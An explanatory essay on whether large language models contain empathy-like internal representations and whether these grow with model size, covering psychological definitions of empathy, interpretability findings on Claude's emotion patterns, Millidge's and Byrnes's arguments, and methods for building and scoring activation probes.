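# Empathy-like representations in large language models and whether they grow stronger with model size

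## Human empathy and the inside of a language model

Large language models are computer programs trained on a very large amount of human writing to predict what text comes next. Chat assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT run on them. When a user shares bad news, these assistants tend to respond with condolences and patience, and people often judge the responses empathic. Researchers have started to look inside the models for what causes this behaviour and to ask whether it resembles human empathy.

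*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message from a user who wrote, "My dog passed away this morning after fourteen years together", and didn't know what to do with the dog's things. An assistant will typically reply that it is sorry and that the things can wait. The researchers recorded the model's internal numbers at the last point before its reply began. A pattern they had already tied to the word "sad" was active, as was a pattern for "loving". The "loving" pattern was active in all twelve scenarios they tried, including a break-in and a daughter's first steps. They took this as consistent with a tendency to reply with empathy.

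When a user is grieving, we can ask whether the model represents that grief, whether anything inside the model matches it, as a friend would feel sad at the news, and whether either of these affects the reply. The "sad" reading helps answer the first question but leaves the other two open, because it could represent the user's sadness or the tone of the sentence about to come. Sofroniew and colleagues found that these patterns track whichever emotion is relevant to processing the current text and predicting what comes next. The patterns alone do not keep a running record of any one person's feelings, including the assistant's.

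### Three things that go by the name of empathy

Psychologists have never agreed on what "empathy" means. *Facial emotion recognition, empathy & psychopathic traits* cites a review that counted 43 definitions. Most of the disagreement is about which of three components to include. Cognitive empathy is working out what another person feels or thinks. Affective empathy is feeling what another person feels because they feel it. Empathic concern is the motivation to help someone because of the state they are in. A vet's receptionist who realises from a caller's voice that he is grieving has cognitive empathy. If his grief makes her sad too, she also has affective empathy. If she stays on the line past closing time for his sake, she is showing empathic concern, whether or not she feels sad herself.

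*The empathic brain* (de Vignemont and Singer, 2006) defines affective empathy strictly, by four conditions: the person is in an emotional state, the state has the same form as another person's, observing or imagining the other person's state caused it, and the person knows that the other is its source. Someone who infers that a friend is anxious without feeling anxious does not meet the first condition. Sympathy need not meet the second, since one can feel sorry for a jealous person without feeling jealous. A baby who cries because other babies are crying shares their state, but may not know that it came from them, as the fourth condition requires.

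The definition doesn't specify how closely the two states must match. It may be enough that both are unpleasant, or they may also have to agree in intensity and in their finer components. The same question comes up in interpreting brain scans of people. For language models, the answer determines how easy the test is to pass, because almost any system that handles emotional text will separate pleasant from unpleasant somewhere in its internal representations.

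The three components of empathy are worth separating because they don't always rise and fall together. The standard evidence for this is psychopathy, a personality disorder marked by lack of remorse, shallow emotion and manipulative behaviour. *Understanding empathy deficits and emotion dysregulation in psychopathy* (Burghart, Sahm and colleagues, 2024) describes the common view that psychopathic people lack affective empathy but have normal cognitive empathy, which would explain how they can charm and manipulate people whose distress does not move them.

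*Refining the link between psychopathy, antisocial behavior, and empathy* (Campos, Pasion and colleagues, 2022) pooled 477 records covering 142,692 people. Samples higher in psychopathy scored about 0.40 standard deviations lower on affective empathy and 0.22 lower on cognitive empathy, so it is too strong to call cognitive empathy in psychopathy "normal". Antisocial groups showed the opposite pattern, scoring 0.43 lower on cognitive empathy but only 0.11 lower on affective empathy. Together, these opposite patterns are better evidence that the two capacities are separate than either would be alone.

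Concern also seems to vary separately from understanding. Radecki, Maurer and colleagues (2026), in *Cortical Structure in Relation to Empathy and Psychopathy in 800 Incarcerated Men*, gave 804 prisoners questionnaires on perspective-taking and empathic concern. Men with high psychopathy scores reported less of both than men with low scores. The gap in concern remained when the researchers held perspective-taking scores constant, but the gap in perspective-taking was no longer significant when they held concern scores constant.

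This evidence relies heavily on self-report, and not everyone accepts the overall picture. Palo Alto University's *When Does a Man Become a Monster?* summarises a 2025 systematic review by Larsen and colleagues of 66 studies of people assessed with the usual psychopathy checklist. Of the 1,672 effects, 89% were not statistically significant. Counting significant results is a crude method, since many small studies can each miss a modest difference that pooling would reveal. But the reviewers found the reporting too patchy to pool, and null results were more common in studies with greater statistical power. Small samples alone would be expected to produce the opposite pattern. The average differences may be real but too small to support the textbook picture of a psychopath who reads everyone perfectly and feels nothing.

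Brain injury provides a different kind of evidence. *Social cognitive function in stroke survivors* reviews a study of 27 patients with right-hemisphere strokes, in which loss of affective empathy was associated with damage to the temporal pole and the anterior insula. In another group of 25 patients with right-hemisphere damage, cognitive empathy was significantly impaired. The two kinds of empathy were not fully separate, because every patient in the first study who had lost affective empathy also had trouble recognizing emotion in a tone of voice.

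A machine could in principle show a starker split between understanding distress and caring about it than any patient does. In the essay *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models*, Beren Millidge considers AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent that only maximises its expected reward. Such an agent would model a person's mind very well in order to predict what the person will do, and would use the model to exploit them. So even strong evidence that a system understands distress is not evidence that it cares.

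### Where the components sit in the brain

Schurz, Radua and colleagues (2020), in *Toward a Hierarchical Model of Social Cognition*, combined 188 brain-imaging studies covering 4,207 participants. They sorted the studies into eleven kinds of task, mapped brain activity for each kind, and used a clustering algorithm to group the maps by similarity. Tasks such as recognizing that somebody holds a false belief fell into one group, with activity along the midline of the cortex and around the temporo-parietal junction, the area above and behind the ear where the temporal and parietal lobes meet. Tasks such as watching a needle go into a hand fell into another, with activity in the insula and the middle part of the cingulate cortex. Studies of empathy for pain consistently find activity in the anterior insula and the anterior cingulate. Researchers dispute how far feeling pain and observing it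 in others produce the same pattern of activity in those two regions.

A third, intermediate group of tasks had a map that correlated with the other two at 0.80 and 0.76, while those two correlated with each other at only 0.46. This group included tasks in which people judge what someone feels from an account of what happened to them. Reading that a stranger's dog has died is such a task, so the natural human comparison for the chatbot case is probably a mixture of inference and sharing.

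People get worse at inferring others' mental states when researchers disrupt the temporo-parietal junction with brain stimulation, according to *Mentalising and depression*, so the link between the region and this ability is more than a correlation. *Empathy in primary progressive aphasia* ties perspective-taking scores to the same region in patients who are gradually losing language. Radecki and colleagues link empathic concern to areas involved in reward, chiefly the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and the striatum. These associations describe brain activity during a task and do not mean that more caring people have more tissue in these areas. Among the 804 prisoners, neither the thickness nor the surface area of the cortex was related to either empathy score.

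### A warning about "affective empathy"

Papers use the term "empathy" inconsistently, and the inconsistency starts in psychology. Researchers have traditionally labelled the concern questionnaire a measure of affective empathy, but Radecki and colleagues object that this conflates concern with affective empathy. Some of the affective deficit reported in the older psychopathy literature may therefore be a deficit of concern.

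*From Encoding to Generation* (Bollepally, Yamauchi and West, 2026), a study of language models, defines affective empathy as generating an appropriate response to another person's emotion. This definition doesn't require the responder to be in any internal state. A better name is expressed empathy, meaning empathy as scored in the text of a reply, regardless of what produced it. The study also compared the emotional content of users' messages with that of the model's replies, and found that the two differed most when the user was furious. A furious reply would have been a closer match, but it would usually have been a worse response.

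### What there is to look at inside a model

The model in that study, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, is small by current standards and makes a convenient specimen. Text enters it as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model looks up each token in a table and gets back a vector, in this case a list of 3,072 numbers. The vectors then pass through 28 layers. In each layer an attention step brings in information from earlier tokens and a second step transforms the result. The layer *adds* what these steps produce to the vector that came in, so that for any one token

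*h*ₗ = *h*ₗ₋₁ + *a*ₗ + *m*ₗ

where *h*ₗ is the vector after layer *l*, *a*ₗ is the contribution of attention and *m*ₗ that of the second step. This running sum is the residual stream, and its value for a token at a given layer is that token's activation. After the last layer the model converts the final token's vector into a score for every possible next token, selects one, appends it to the text and starts again. Other models have the same plan with different dimensions. *When Emotion Descriptors Fail* gives a range from dozens of layers to potentially more than a hundred.

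This model produces about 2.7 million numbers for a thirty-token message (30 tokens × 29 levels, counting the initial lookup, × 3,072 numbers each). If the model represents the user's grief, the representation is somewhere in those numbers. Sofroniew and colleagues could look for it at the colon just before the assistant's reply because attention lets the colon's vector hold information from the whole message by the middle layers. The model computes the first word of the reply from that vector.

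The model computes new activations for every text, but its parameters, the numbers that determine what each layer does to its input, stay fixed after training. Model size means the number of parameters, and the "3B" in the name stands for roughly three billion. "Instruct" means the model is instruction-tuned, or trained further to follow requests as an assistant. A base model has only learned to predict text, and it might continue the message about the dog as a forum thread or a short story. Sofroniew and colleagues compare the assistant to a character in a novel and the model to the author, which is one more reason to be careful about whose sadness a "sad" pattern represents.

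### What a finding can claim

Suppose a researcher finds that a quantity among those 2.7 million numbers goes up when users are sadder. That quantity is a correlate, meaning that it varies with something related to empathy, but it may not cause the model's behaviour or involve any feeling. Each stronger claim needs evidence beyond what supports the one before it.

1. The information is there to decode. From the activations alone, a simple classifier can tell grieving users from cheerful ones.
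2. Its organisation resembles the human one. Grief lies close to sadness and a long way from joy.
3. It affects the output. Change it and the reply changes.
4. It works as empathy does. The user's state brings on a matching state in the model, the model keeps track of whose it was, and the result moves the model to help.
5. The model feels it.

Decoding is the easiest of these to achieve. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) repeated the protocol from the Claude study using static word vectors, which have no layers and ignore context. Each word gets one fixed list of numbers based on the words that tend to appear near it in text. Averages of these vectors were enough to identify the emotion in a story, on new topics, even when the writer had avoided naming it. For example, one of the original stories for "desperate" describes a man who is facing arrest, out of work and left by his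 wife. It never uses the word "desperate", but it contains many words that tend to appear near it. Static word vectors can't plausibly have empathy, so successful decoding shows little more than that the information is present.

Some of the Claude results are harder to explain this way. In one test, Sofroniew and colleagues kept a sentence about taking Tylenol for back pain almost constant and varied only the dose, from safe to dangerous. The emotion readings changed with the dose, though an average over the words would barely change. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) also describes how the representations are organised. It notes that Claude represents related emotions more similarly, and that the main axes of variation approximate valence (how pleasant an emotion is) and arousal (how intense it is), the dimensions psychologists use for human emotion.

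Researchers test whether a pattern affects a model's output by changing the model's activations. When Sofroniew and colleagues added the "blissful" pattern to Claude's activations while it read about an activity, its preference for that activity rose by 212 points on a chess-style rating. Adding the "hostile" pattern lowered it by 303 points. This is good causal evidence that emotion patterns affect preferences, but it doesn't show that the "sad" pattern makes Claude kinder to someone whose dog has died.

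To establish the fourth claim, researchers would have to find more than a pattern that makes text sound sorrowful. Human empathy is an awkward standard for comparison because it depends so much on who is suffering. In one experiment that De Vignemont and Singer describe, volunteers played a game with people and then watched them in pain. Both men and women showed activity in the anterior insula and anterior cingulate when a fair player was hurt. When an unfair player was hurt, the men showed no such activity, and areas associated with reward became more active instead. It is debatable whether a model would have to reproduce this partiality to count as working like human empathy, or would be better off without it.

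Experiments on language models so far bear on the first four claims. Sofroniew and colleagues call the patterns of behaviour they found "functional emotions", and state that these do not imply any subjective experience. Researchers disagree about whether empathy has to be conscious even in people. Some philosophers define it as a conscious experience, while neuroscientists tend to hold that people share feelings without being aware of it. De Vignemont and Singer thought empathy could be studied without settling that question first.

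## Why training on text might produce empathy-like states, and why size might matter

Emotion patterns such as Claude's "sad" pattern form during training, without developers writing them in. There are two main arguments for why this would happen. According to the predictive argument, models develop cognitive empathy because it helps them predict the next word of human writing. Beren Millidge's argument is based on how an agent learns what is good and bad for itself. If it is correct, models would also develop affective empathy and empathic concern. Millidge tentatively predicts that empathy grows with model size.

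### Predicting what people write

During training, a language model processes text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training procedure computes a penalty of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model assigned to the token that came next, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the penalty. Sofroniew and colleagues argue that representing people's emotions probably helps the model predict the next token. A frustrated customer words a message differently from a satisfied one, and a desperate character in a story makes different choices from a calm one.

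*OmniSimulator* (2026), a paper on predicting what users of online platforms will do next, has a formula that makes the idea precise:

*p*(*y* | *H*, *x*) = Σ_z *p*(*y* | *z*, *x*) · *p*(*z* | *H*)

Here *H* is what the person has done so far, *x* is the current situation, *y* is what they do next, and *z* is a hidden state of mind that includes emotion and fatigue. Suppose a customer's messages about a late parcel make it 80% likely that she is frustrated and 20% likely that she is calm. If frustrated customers ask for a refund 50% of the time and calm ones 10% of the time, the chance that she asks is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.42. A model that ignored her mood and treated frustration and calm as equally likely would estimate 0.30. If she does ask for a refund, that model's penalty is 1.20, compared with 0.87 for a model that inferred her mood from her messages.

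The formula explains why tracking emotion would improve prediction, but a network could learn to output 0.42 without computing anything like *z*. Better evidence comes from a network trained to generate reviews. *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2017) describes one unit, out of the network's 4,096, whose value separated positive reviews from negative ones. A simple threshold on that unit classified 92.30% of a set of film reviews correctly, and using all 4,096 units raised the figure only to 92.88%. Learning to predict text had concentrated nearly all of the network's information about sentiment in that unit. Reviews are a favourable case, though, because whether the writer liked what they were reviewing affects almost every sentence.

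*Affect-LM* (Ghosh, Chollet and colleagues, 2017) measured how much information about emotion helps a model predict ordinary talk. The researchers gave a small language model five extra yes-or-no inputs, which recorded whether the preceding words included any from a dictionary's lists for positive emotion, negative emotion, anger, sadness and anxiety. They scored the model by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words it is choosing between, so lower is better. Averaged over four collections of speech, perplexity fell from 73.98 to 72.54, or about 2%. The improvement was 0.2% on phone calls between strangers and 3.4% on videos of people giving their opinions. Ghosh and colleagues note that the gain was larger where people used more emotional words, but interviews about psychological distress don't fit that pattern, because they contained more emotional words than the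 phone calls and perplexity fell by only 0.1%.

These gains are small and hard to interpret. The extra inputs came from words the ordinary model had already read, so it may already have been using most of the emotional information in them. A word list is also a crude measure of emotion. The experiment supports the claim that emotion helps prediction, but it doesn't establish how strongly training pushes a model to represent emotion.

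A recent experiment suggests that imitating text can teach a model how someone sounds without teaching it what they think. In *HumanLM*, Wu, Choi and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter model to predict how particular people would respond to material such as news stories and Reddit posts. One version, trained by next-token prediction on the people's real replies, copied their tone well but often expressed the opposite opinion. Another learned to describe the person's state before replying, including their beliefs, goals, values, stance and emotions, and an AI judge rewarded descriptions that fitted the real reply. Its replies matched the real ones 17% better than those of a third version, which was trained with similar rewards and also reasoned before replying, but wasn't trained to describe these states.

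Inferring people's states therefore helps to predict them, as the argument requires. But emotion was only one of six kinds of state, and on the Reddit data the quality of a reply was most closely associated with correctly inferring the person's goal and stance. The failure of plain next-token training counts less against the argument than it seems to, because this was a short extra round of training on a narrow set of replies. The original training covers vastly more text, and a model can't keep lowering its penalty there by copying tone alone.

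### From predicting characters to playing one

Extending the predictive argument to chatbots requires accounting for assistant training, which teaches a model to write the lines of one particular character. The easiest way for the model to learn this is to reuse what it already has for writing characters in general. Sofroniew and colleagues compared Claude Sonnet 4.5 with its base model by measuring the same emotion patterns in both, just before the reply. Across the patterns, the two models' readings correlated at 0.83 on neutral questions and 0.67 on emotionally difficult ones. Training had shifted the assistant towards subdued states such as "reflective" and "gloomy" and away from "playful" and "exuberant", and the shift was similar for both kinds of question.

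One of the difficult messages came from a user who had stopped talking to most people because only the AI understood them. The "loving" and "empathetic" patterns were highly active in both the base model and the assistant, so the warmth did not begin with assistant training. However, the researchers used one set of patterns for both models and assumed that the patterns kept their meaning, so they would have missed any new pattern that assistant training created.

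The model learns from text to infer and portray feelings, an ability that can serve any purpose. Human writing includes bullies as well as nurses, and a bully's next taunt is easier to predict if the model can infer what will hurt. In *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models*, Millidge expects any predictive model with enough capacity and data to learn to model minds, because doing so improves many predictions. As with AIXI, a model could do this without caring about those minds.

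Using oneself as a model for another person need not produce care for them. In *Artificial Empathy*, Kuhn, Pang and Chauhan (2026) trained an agent to collect food on a 15-by-15 grid, then used its network as the starting point for working out what a different agent was doing. The other agent headed for an edge of the grid, while a decoy moved at random. After 35 rounds, the system imitated the other agent far better than chance. Kuhn and colleagues call the task "purely epistemic". The system learned the other agent's goal, but nothing in the set-up gave it a reason to help. They leave combining the two agents' goals to future work.

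### Millidge's argument

Millidge thinks the basic form of empathy is a by-product of how mammals learn, whereas many accounts treat it as a special ability that evolved because animals that help each other do better. An animal's brain builds a detailed internal description of its situation, but its built-in reward signals are few and simple, such as pain or a pleasant taste. The animal can't try out every possible situation, so its brain learns a reward model, which takes the description of a situation and estimates how good or bad it will be, based on situations the animal has been through. Millidge claims that a reward model fitted only to the animal's own experiences will also react to other animals' experiences, provided the brain describes the two in similar terms.

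A toy case shows how this works. Describe each situation with three numbers, (pain, self, other), and let the reward model score it by multiplying each number by a weight and adding up:

score = *w*₁ · pain + *w*₂ · self + *w*₃ · other

The agent has had two experiences. Its own pain, (1, 1, 0), was worth −1, so *w*₁ + *w*₂ = −1. Its own comfort, (0, 1, 0), was worth 0, so *w*₂ = 0 and *w*₁ = −1. Neither experience involved anyone else, so *w*₃ could be anything. Learning methods tend to favour the smallest weights that fit, which here are (−1, 0, 0). When the agent first sees someone else in pain, (1, 0, 1), these weights give a score of −1, the same as for its own pain.

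The result depends on the agent using one "pain" coordinate for everybody. Suppose it uses separate pain coordinates instead, so that each situation is written as (own pain, other's pain, self, other). Its own pain is (1, 0, 1, 0), its own comfort is (0, 0, 1, 0), and the smallest weights that fit are (−1, 0, 0, 0). Another's pain is (0, 1, 0, 1), which scores 0, so there is no spillover. Millidge doubts that a brain would keep all its concepts separate like this, because it would have to store each one twice and would need about twice as much experience to learn them.

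In an intermediate case, a stranger's pain might register as only 0.4 on the shared coordinate and so score −0.4. Millidge therefore expects empathy to come in degrees and to be stronger towards those who resemble oneself, and he points out that people do empathise more with their own group and with species closer to ours. He also thinks the mechanism operates in two systems in the brain. When a system that predicts rewards also responds to another's situation, it produces a motive to help, which is empathic concern. When a system that predicts bodily reactions such as flinching does the same, the observer feels something of the other's pain, which is affective empathy.

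For the spillover to happen, the agent must represent the world well enough to recognise that a stranger's grimace and its own burnt hand are both instances of pain, and its reward model must generalise from one to the other. Larger models tend to be better at both, so Millidge suggests that empathy perhaps increases with model capacity. He adds that larger reward models may also draw finer distinctions, and an agent that distinguished its own pain from someone else's would not have the spillover.

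### Would the spillover last?

In comments under the post, Steven Byrnes asked what happens when the agent finds out it was wrong. If watching someone eat chocolate makes me expect chocolate, and none arrives, my brain should register the error and stop expecting it. He developed this into a full reply, *Against empathy-by-default* (2024). A child who likes tofu may have warm feelings about feta at first sight, since both are white and come in cubes, but those feelings stop mattering once the child tastes it. Byrnes thinks another person's happiness is at least as easy to tell apart from one's own as feta is from tofu.

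The toy case supports him, with a qualification. Suppose the agent also learns that another's pain and another's comfort are both worth 0 to it. No weights on (pain, self, other) can fit all four experiences, because the model has to give pain the same weight whoever feels it. The least-squares fit is (−0.5, −0.25, 0.25), which still scores another's pain half a point below another's comfort. But if the agent can use one more coordinate, which is 1 only when the agent itself is in pain, a weight of −1 there and 0 everywhere else fits all four experiences and removes the spillover. Spillover can therefore survive correction in a model too simple to weight its own pain separately from another's, so on this account greater capacity would tend to *reduce* empathy.

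Millidge replied that people do become desensitised with experience. Where empathy persists, he thinks other parts of the brain respond to the spillover signal by supplying real reward or punishment, depending on whether the other person is a friend or an enemy. This is a significant concession, because lasting empathy then depends on extra mechanisms. Byrnes proposes one in *Social drives 1*, an innate "compassion / spite circuit" with a friend-or-enemy setting. A commenter in the thread *I expected quite different argument for empathy* offered a more modest version of Millidge's thesis, in which only the *potential* for empathy arises without extra mechanisms.

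The evidence from rats and people doesn't settle whether empathy arises by default or evolved specially. Millidge cites rats that will not pull a lever for food if doing so shocks another rat, but evolution could have built in that reluctance specially. He also cites a brain-recording study of Israeli and Palestinian adolescents, who at first responded empathically to both sides, then suppressed that response to the other side. This fits the view that empathy is the default and people learn to restrict it, but an innate response that begins broadly would produce the same pattern. Byrnes has the stronger argument about lasting concern. He agrees with Millidge, however, that the *descriptions* of one's own and other people's states continue to overlap, and researchers can look for that overlap inside a language model.

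### Does the argument carry over to language models?

The toy agent's empathy began with its own pain, which was worth −1. Next-token training has no equivalent of that pain. The penalty depends on how well the model predicted a token, so it is no higher for a sentence about agony than for an equally predictable sentence about the weather. Sofroniew and colleagues add that a model at this stage has no privileged first-person perspective. When it writes "I", the word refers to one of thousands of different people and not to the model.

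Later training does use rewards, often from a learned reward model. Unlike Millidge's, this reward model scores replies. If human raters like considerate answers, it will score those highly and the assistant will become more considerate. That would be direct training in expressed empathy, with no spillover from the assistant's own good and bad states. In the experiment by Wu and colleagues, for instance, the reward measured how well the output matched what a real person had written.

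For a language model, the nearest equivalent to a bad experience is probably failure at a task. Developers increasingly train models on long tasks with rewards for success, and Sofroniew and colleagues found that the "frustrated" pattern became active during such training when a program did not respond as expected. If a model represents its own failures and a user's failures alike, it could learn to expect low reward from its own and extend that expectation to the user's, but nobody has shown that this happens. One commenter on Millidge's post doubted that an AI would have enough in common with us, since it shares neither our bodies nor our evolutionary history and might well model itself separately from humans. Millidge answered that this depends on how the AI comes to conceive of itself, which its training data will influence. Early measurements are mixed on whether models represent their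 own states and others' in the same way. In Claude, the patterns for the current speaker's emotions and the other speaker's are nearly unrelated.

### What to look for

If the predictive argument is right, base models should contain emotion patterns before any assistant training. Even small models should separate pleasant from unpleasant, as the 2017 review network did. Finer distinctions, such as telling a polite message from one that hides resentment, should appear as models grow. Improvement should slow once the remaining distinctions barely help prediction. A user's distress should also be equally easy to decode whether the model is about to write a cruel reply or a kind one.

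Millidge's argument also implies that a probe fitted only to a model's own setbacks should respond to other people's distress, most strongly when those people resemble the character the model is playing. The shared pattern should affect the model's choices too. The equivalent of the rats' lever experiment would be a model that gives up reward to spare someone else, even though its training never rewarded kindness.

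Byrnes's essay is compatible with self-other overlap either rising or falling with model size, so neither trend alone would confirm or refute it. A better test would measure both the overlap and the models' choices, using the same models at several sizes. If Byrnes is right, larger models may still describe their own distress and other people's in similar terms without the similarity affecting what they do.

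## How a probe measures an emotional or empathic state

Testing these predictions requires a way to read a state such as sadness from a model's activations. Researchers usually use a probe, a small classifier trained on those activations while the model's parameters stay fixed. The probe learns which combination of activations goes with sadness.

### From texts to activations

To build a sadness probe, researchers collect texts that convey sadness (the positives) and texts that don't (the negatives). They run the model on each text and save its activations. Then they pick a layer and a token position, fit the probe on some of the texts, and test it on the rest.

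The labels on the texts determine what the probe measures. Bollepally and colleagues used short descriptions of situations, each labelled with an emotion, so their probes detect the emotion in someone's account of what happened to them. *Detection ≠ Reliable Control* (Jisun, 2026) instead used supportive replies, 100 rated high and 100 rated low for each aspect of empathy. The ratings follow EPITOME, a scheme that scores replies for emotional reactions, interpretations (showing an understanding of what the person feels) and explorations (asking about what they left unsaid). A probe fitted to these ratings measures something related to expressed empathy.

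A probe's result also depends on which tokens it uses. Bollepally and colleagues averaged the activations over all the tokens in a text. Jisun used the last token before the reply, as Sofroniew and colleagues did. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) gave Llama 2 models true and false statements and found that the activations around the full stop at the end of a statement held information about the whole statement. When they used the last word instead, the largest differences between activations sometimes reflected the word itself, such as "China", rather than whether the statement was true.

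To choose a layer, researchers usually fit a probe at each layer and compare the scores. If they use scores on the test texts, their choice depends partly on luck, since the best of 29 layers will look good by chance. Bollepally and colleagues avoided this by setting aside 20% of their texts for testing. They compared layers by cross-validation on the other 80%, fitting each probe on four fifths of those texts and checking it on the remaining fifth, in rotation. They then tested the chosen probe once on the texts they had set aside.

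A probe needs to be tested on new texts because each activation contains so many numbers. With 200 texts and 3,072 numbers for each, a flat boundary can almost always separate the positives from the negatives perfectly, even if the labels were assigned at random. A perfect score on the texts used for fitting is therefore not evidence that the probe detects sadness.

### Two ways to find a direction

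The simplest probe takes the average activation of the positives, μ⁺, and subtracts the average activation of the negatives, μ⁻:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

This difference of means, θ, is a direction in activation space. The score for a new text with activation *h* is the dot product θ · *h*, which multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the results. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that paired texts have an advantage because the subtraction cancels whatever the pair has in common. If one message says that a dog died this morning and its partner says that the dog had a bath this morning, the dog and the morning largely cancel.

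Logistic regression learns its direction, *w*, by trying to classify the texts correctly. It converts a score into a probability of being positive:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w* · *h* + *b*))

Here *b* is a constant that shifts the cut-off. The fitting procedure looks for the *w* and *b* that minimise

−Σ [*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)] + λ‖*w*‖²

where *y* is 1 for a positive text and 0 for a negative one. The first part penalises confident mistakes. The second part penalises large weights, which makes the probe less likely to seize on accidents in a small set of texts, and λ sets how strongly.

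Difference of means and logistic regression can give different directions for the same data. Suppose an activation has only two numbers, and that sadness adds (1, 0) to it while formality adds (2, 2). A casual sad text and a formal sad text then sit at (1, 0) and (3, 2), and their neutral counterparts at (0, 0) and (2, 2). The difference of means is (2, 1) − (1, 1) = (1, 0), which is exactly what sadness adds. But this direction classifies the texts poorly because formality also raises the first number, so the formal neutral text scores 2 and the casual sad text only 1. Logistic regression with a negligible penalty gives the direction (1, −1), which cancels out formality and scores both sad texts at 1 and both neutral ones at 0. This direction detects sadness better, but it differs from the one along which the model represents sadness.

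Marks and Tegmark described this weakness and tested whether it matters. They shifted Llama-2-13B's activations along each probe's direction to see whether the model would treat false statements as true. On a scale where 0 is no effect and 1 is a complete switch, the difference-of-means probe fitted to statements about cities scored 0.77 and the logistic regression probe scored 0.13, even though the probes classified the statements about equally well. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the two scored 0.58 and 0.55, so the choice of method does not always make such a large difference.

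### Scoring the probe

AUROC is the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen sad text higher than a randomly chosen neutral one. Suppose the probe gives three sad texts scores of 3, 2 and 1, and two neutral texts scores of 0 and 1.5. Only one of the six possible pairs is in the wrong order (1 against 1.5), so AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

Accuracy, the share of texts classified correctly, depends on where researchers put the cut-off. With a cut-off of 1.375, halfway between the two group averages, this probe gets three of the five texts right. With a cut-off of 0.5, it gets four right. Accuracy is also misleading when one group is much larger. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (Choi and Weber, 2026), the number of usable texts per emotion ranged from 101 to 2,212 in one model. A probe comparing the emotions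 with the fewest and most texts could be right 96% of the time by always guessing the more common one. Choi and Weber therefore discarded texts from the larger group until the two groups were the same size.

AUROC only uses the order of the scores. Cohen's *d* measures how far apart the groups are, in units of their typical spread:

*d* = (average positive score − average negative score) / *s*

where *s* is the pooled standard deviation, a weighted combination of the spread within each group. In the example the averages are 2 and 0.75 and *s* is 1.02, so *d* is 1.22. If both groups follow bell curves with the same spread, a *d* of 1 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.76, a *d* of 2 to 0.92 and a *d* of 3 to 0.98. This makes *d* more informative near the top, where AUROC has little room left. It is also more sensitive to odd values. If the score of 3 had been 30, AUROC would stay the same but *d*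 would *fall* to 0.76, because the outlier increases the spread more than it separates the averages.

With more than two emotions, accuracy and AUROC have different chance levels, which are easy to confuse. Guessing among eight equally common emotions gives an accuracy of 12.5%, but an AUROC calculated for each emotion against the rest and then averaged still has a chance level of 0.5. *Whether, Not Which* (Keeman, 2026) compares eight-emotion AUROCs with a baseline of 12.5%, which makes them look further above chance than they are.

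### What can fool a probe

A sadness probe may respond to little more than words like "devastated". To test for this, researchers can write texts that convey an emotion through events alone, as Keeman did. They can also fit a second classifier to word counts, without using the model, and measure how much the probe improves on it. Bollepally and colleagues used TF-IDF, a version of word counts that gives less weight to words found in many of the texts. But texts without emotion words can still contain words like "urn" and "funeral", so the averaged static word vectors used in *World Properties without World Models* are a better baseline and harder to beat.

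If every sad text is about a death, the probe may be detecting death rather than sadness. Keeman wrote about each emotion in three settings (for grief, a bereavement, a ruined career and the end of a relationship) and added neutral texts on the same topics. The strictest way to use such a set is to fit the probe on some topics and test it on others. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) states the general rule that a probe for a real property should work on new kinds of examples and should not respond to other properties that tend to occur alongside it.

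A probe can appear to detect one property when it is detecting another that correlates with it. Marks and Tegmark trained a probe to separate likely from unlikely text, without using truth labels. It still classified true and false statements about Spanish words accurately, because truth and likelihood were strongly correlated in that dataset (0.95). On datasets where the two were negatively correlated, it did worse than chance. An equivalent test of a sadness probe would include cheerful texts about funerals and miserable ones about weddings.

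A flexible probe can also learn the task by itself, using information the model never organised for that purpose. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check, demonstrated on parts of speech such as noun and verb. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and fitted the same kind of probe to the random tags. These tags had no relation to language, so the probe could predict them only by memorising. They call real-task accuracy minus random-task accuracy *selectivity*. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5, so its extra flexibility went almost entirely into memorising.

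Critics have found faults with this check. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), accuracy on the random tags dropped substantially when the researchers replaced the trained model with one with random weights. The control therefore reflects how easily the activations reveal a word's identity as well as how flexible the probe is. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the random task can be rather trivial and look nothing like language. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) offers an alternative that needs less tuning. This method measures how briefly the labels can be written down given the activations, so a property counts as more strongly encoded when a simpler probe can extract it.

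The control needs adapting for emotion because whole stories, unlike words, don't recur between the fitting texts and the test texts. A probe that memorises a random label for each story therefore does no better on new ones. The random labels would have to be assigned to something that does recur, such as a topic or a character's name. A simpler check is to shuffle the labels many times and see how good a result chance can produce. Choi and Weber did this 2,000 times for each layer when they compared a model's map of emotions with human ratings.

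Sad texts may also differ from neutral ones in style, for instance by being longer or more vivid. To control for this, Keeman wrote extra neutral stories that matched the emotional ones in word count, sentence structure and sensory detail. Jisun made a statistical correction instead. A separate sentence-embedding model turns each text into a vector that summarises its content and wording, and a classifier reduces the vector to one surface score. Regression then predicts the probe's score from the surface score, and Jisun recalculates *d* from the part of the probe's score that the regression doesn't predict. If *d* stays large, the surface score doesn't explain the separation. The correction also removes some differences in meaning, because sentence embeddings capture meaning as well as style, and it can miss many features of style because it relies on a single score.

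A probe's task can be too easy to reveal differences between layers. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), a probe scored 1.000 at every one of a model's 32 layers, even though changing the activations had its largest effect at layer 5. When every score is 1, researchers need a harder task, such as choosing among eight emotions or telling fear from anxiety, to compare layers or models.

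### Why decoding does not show use

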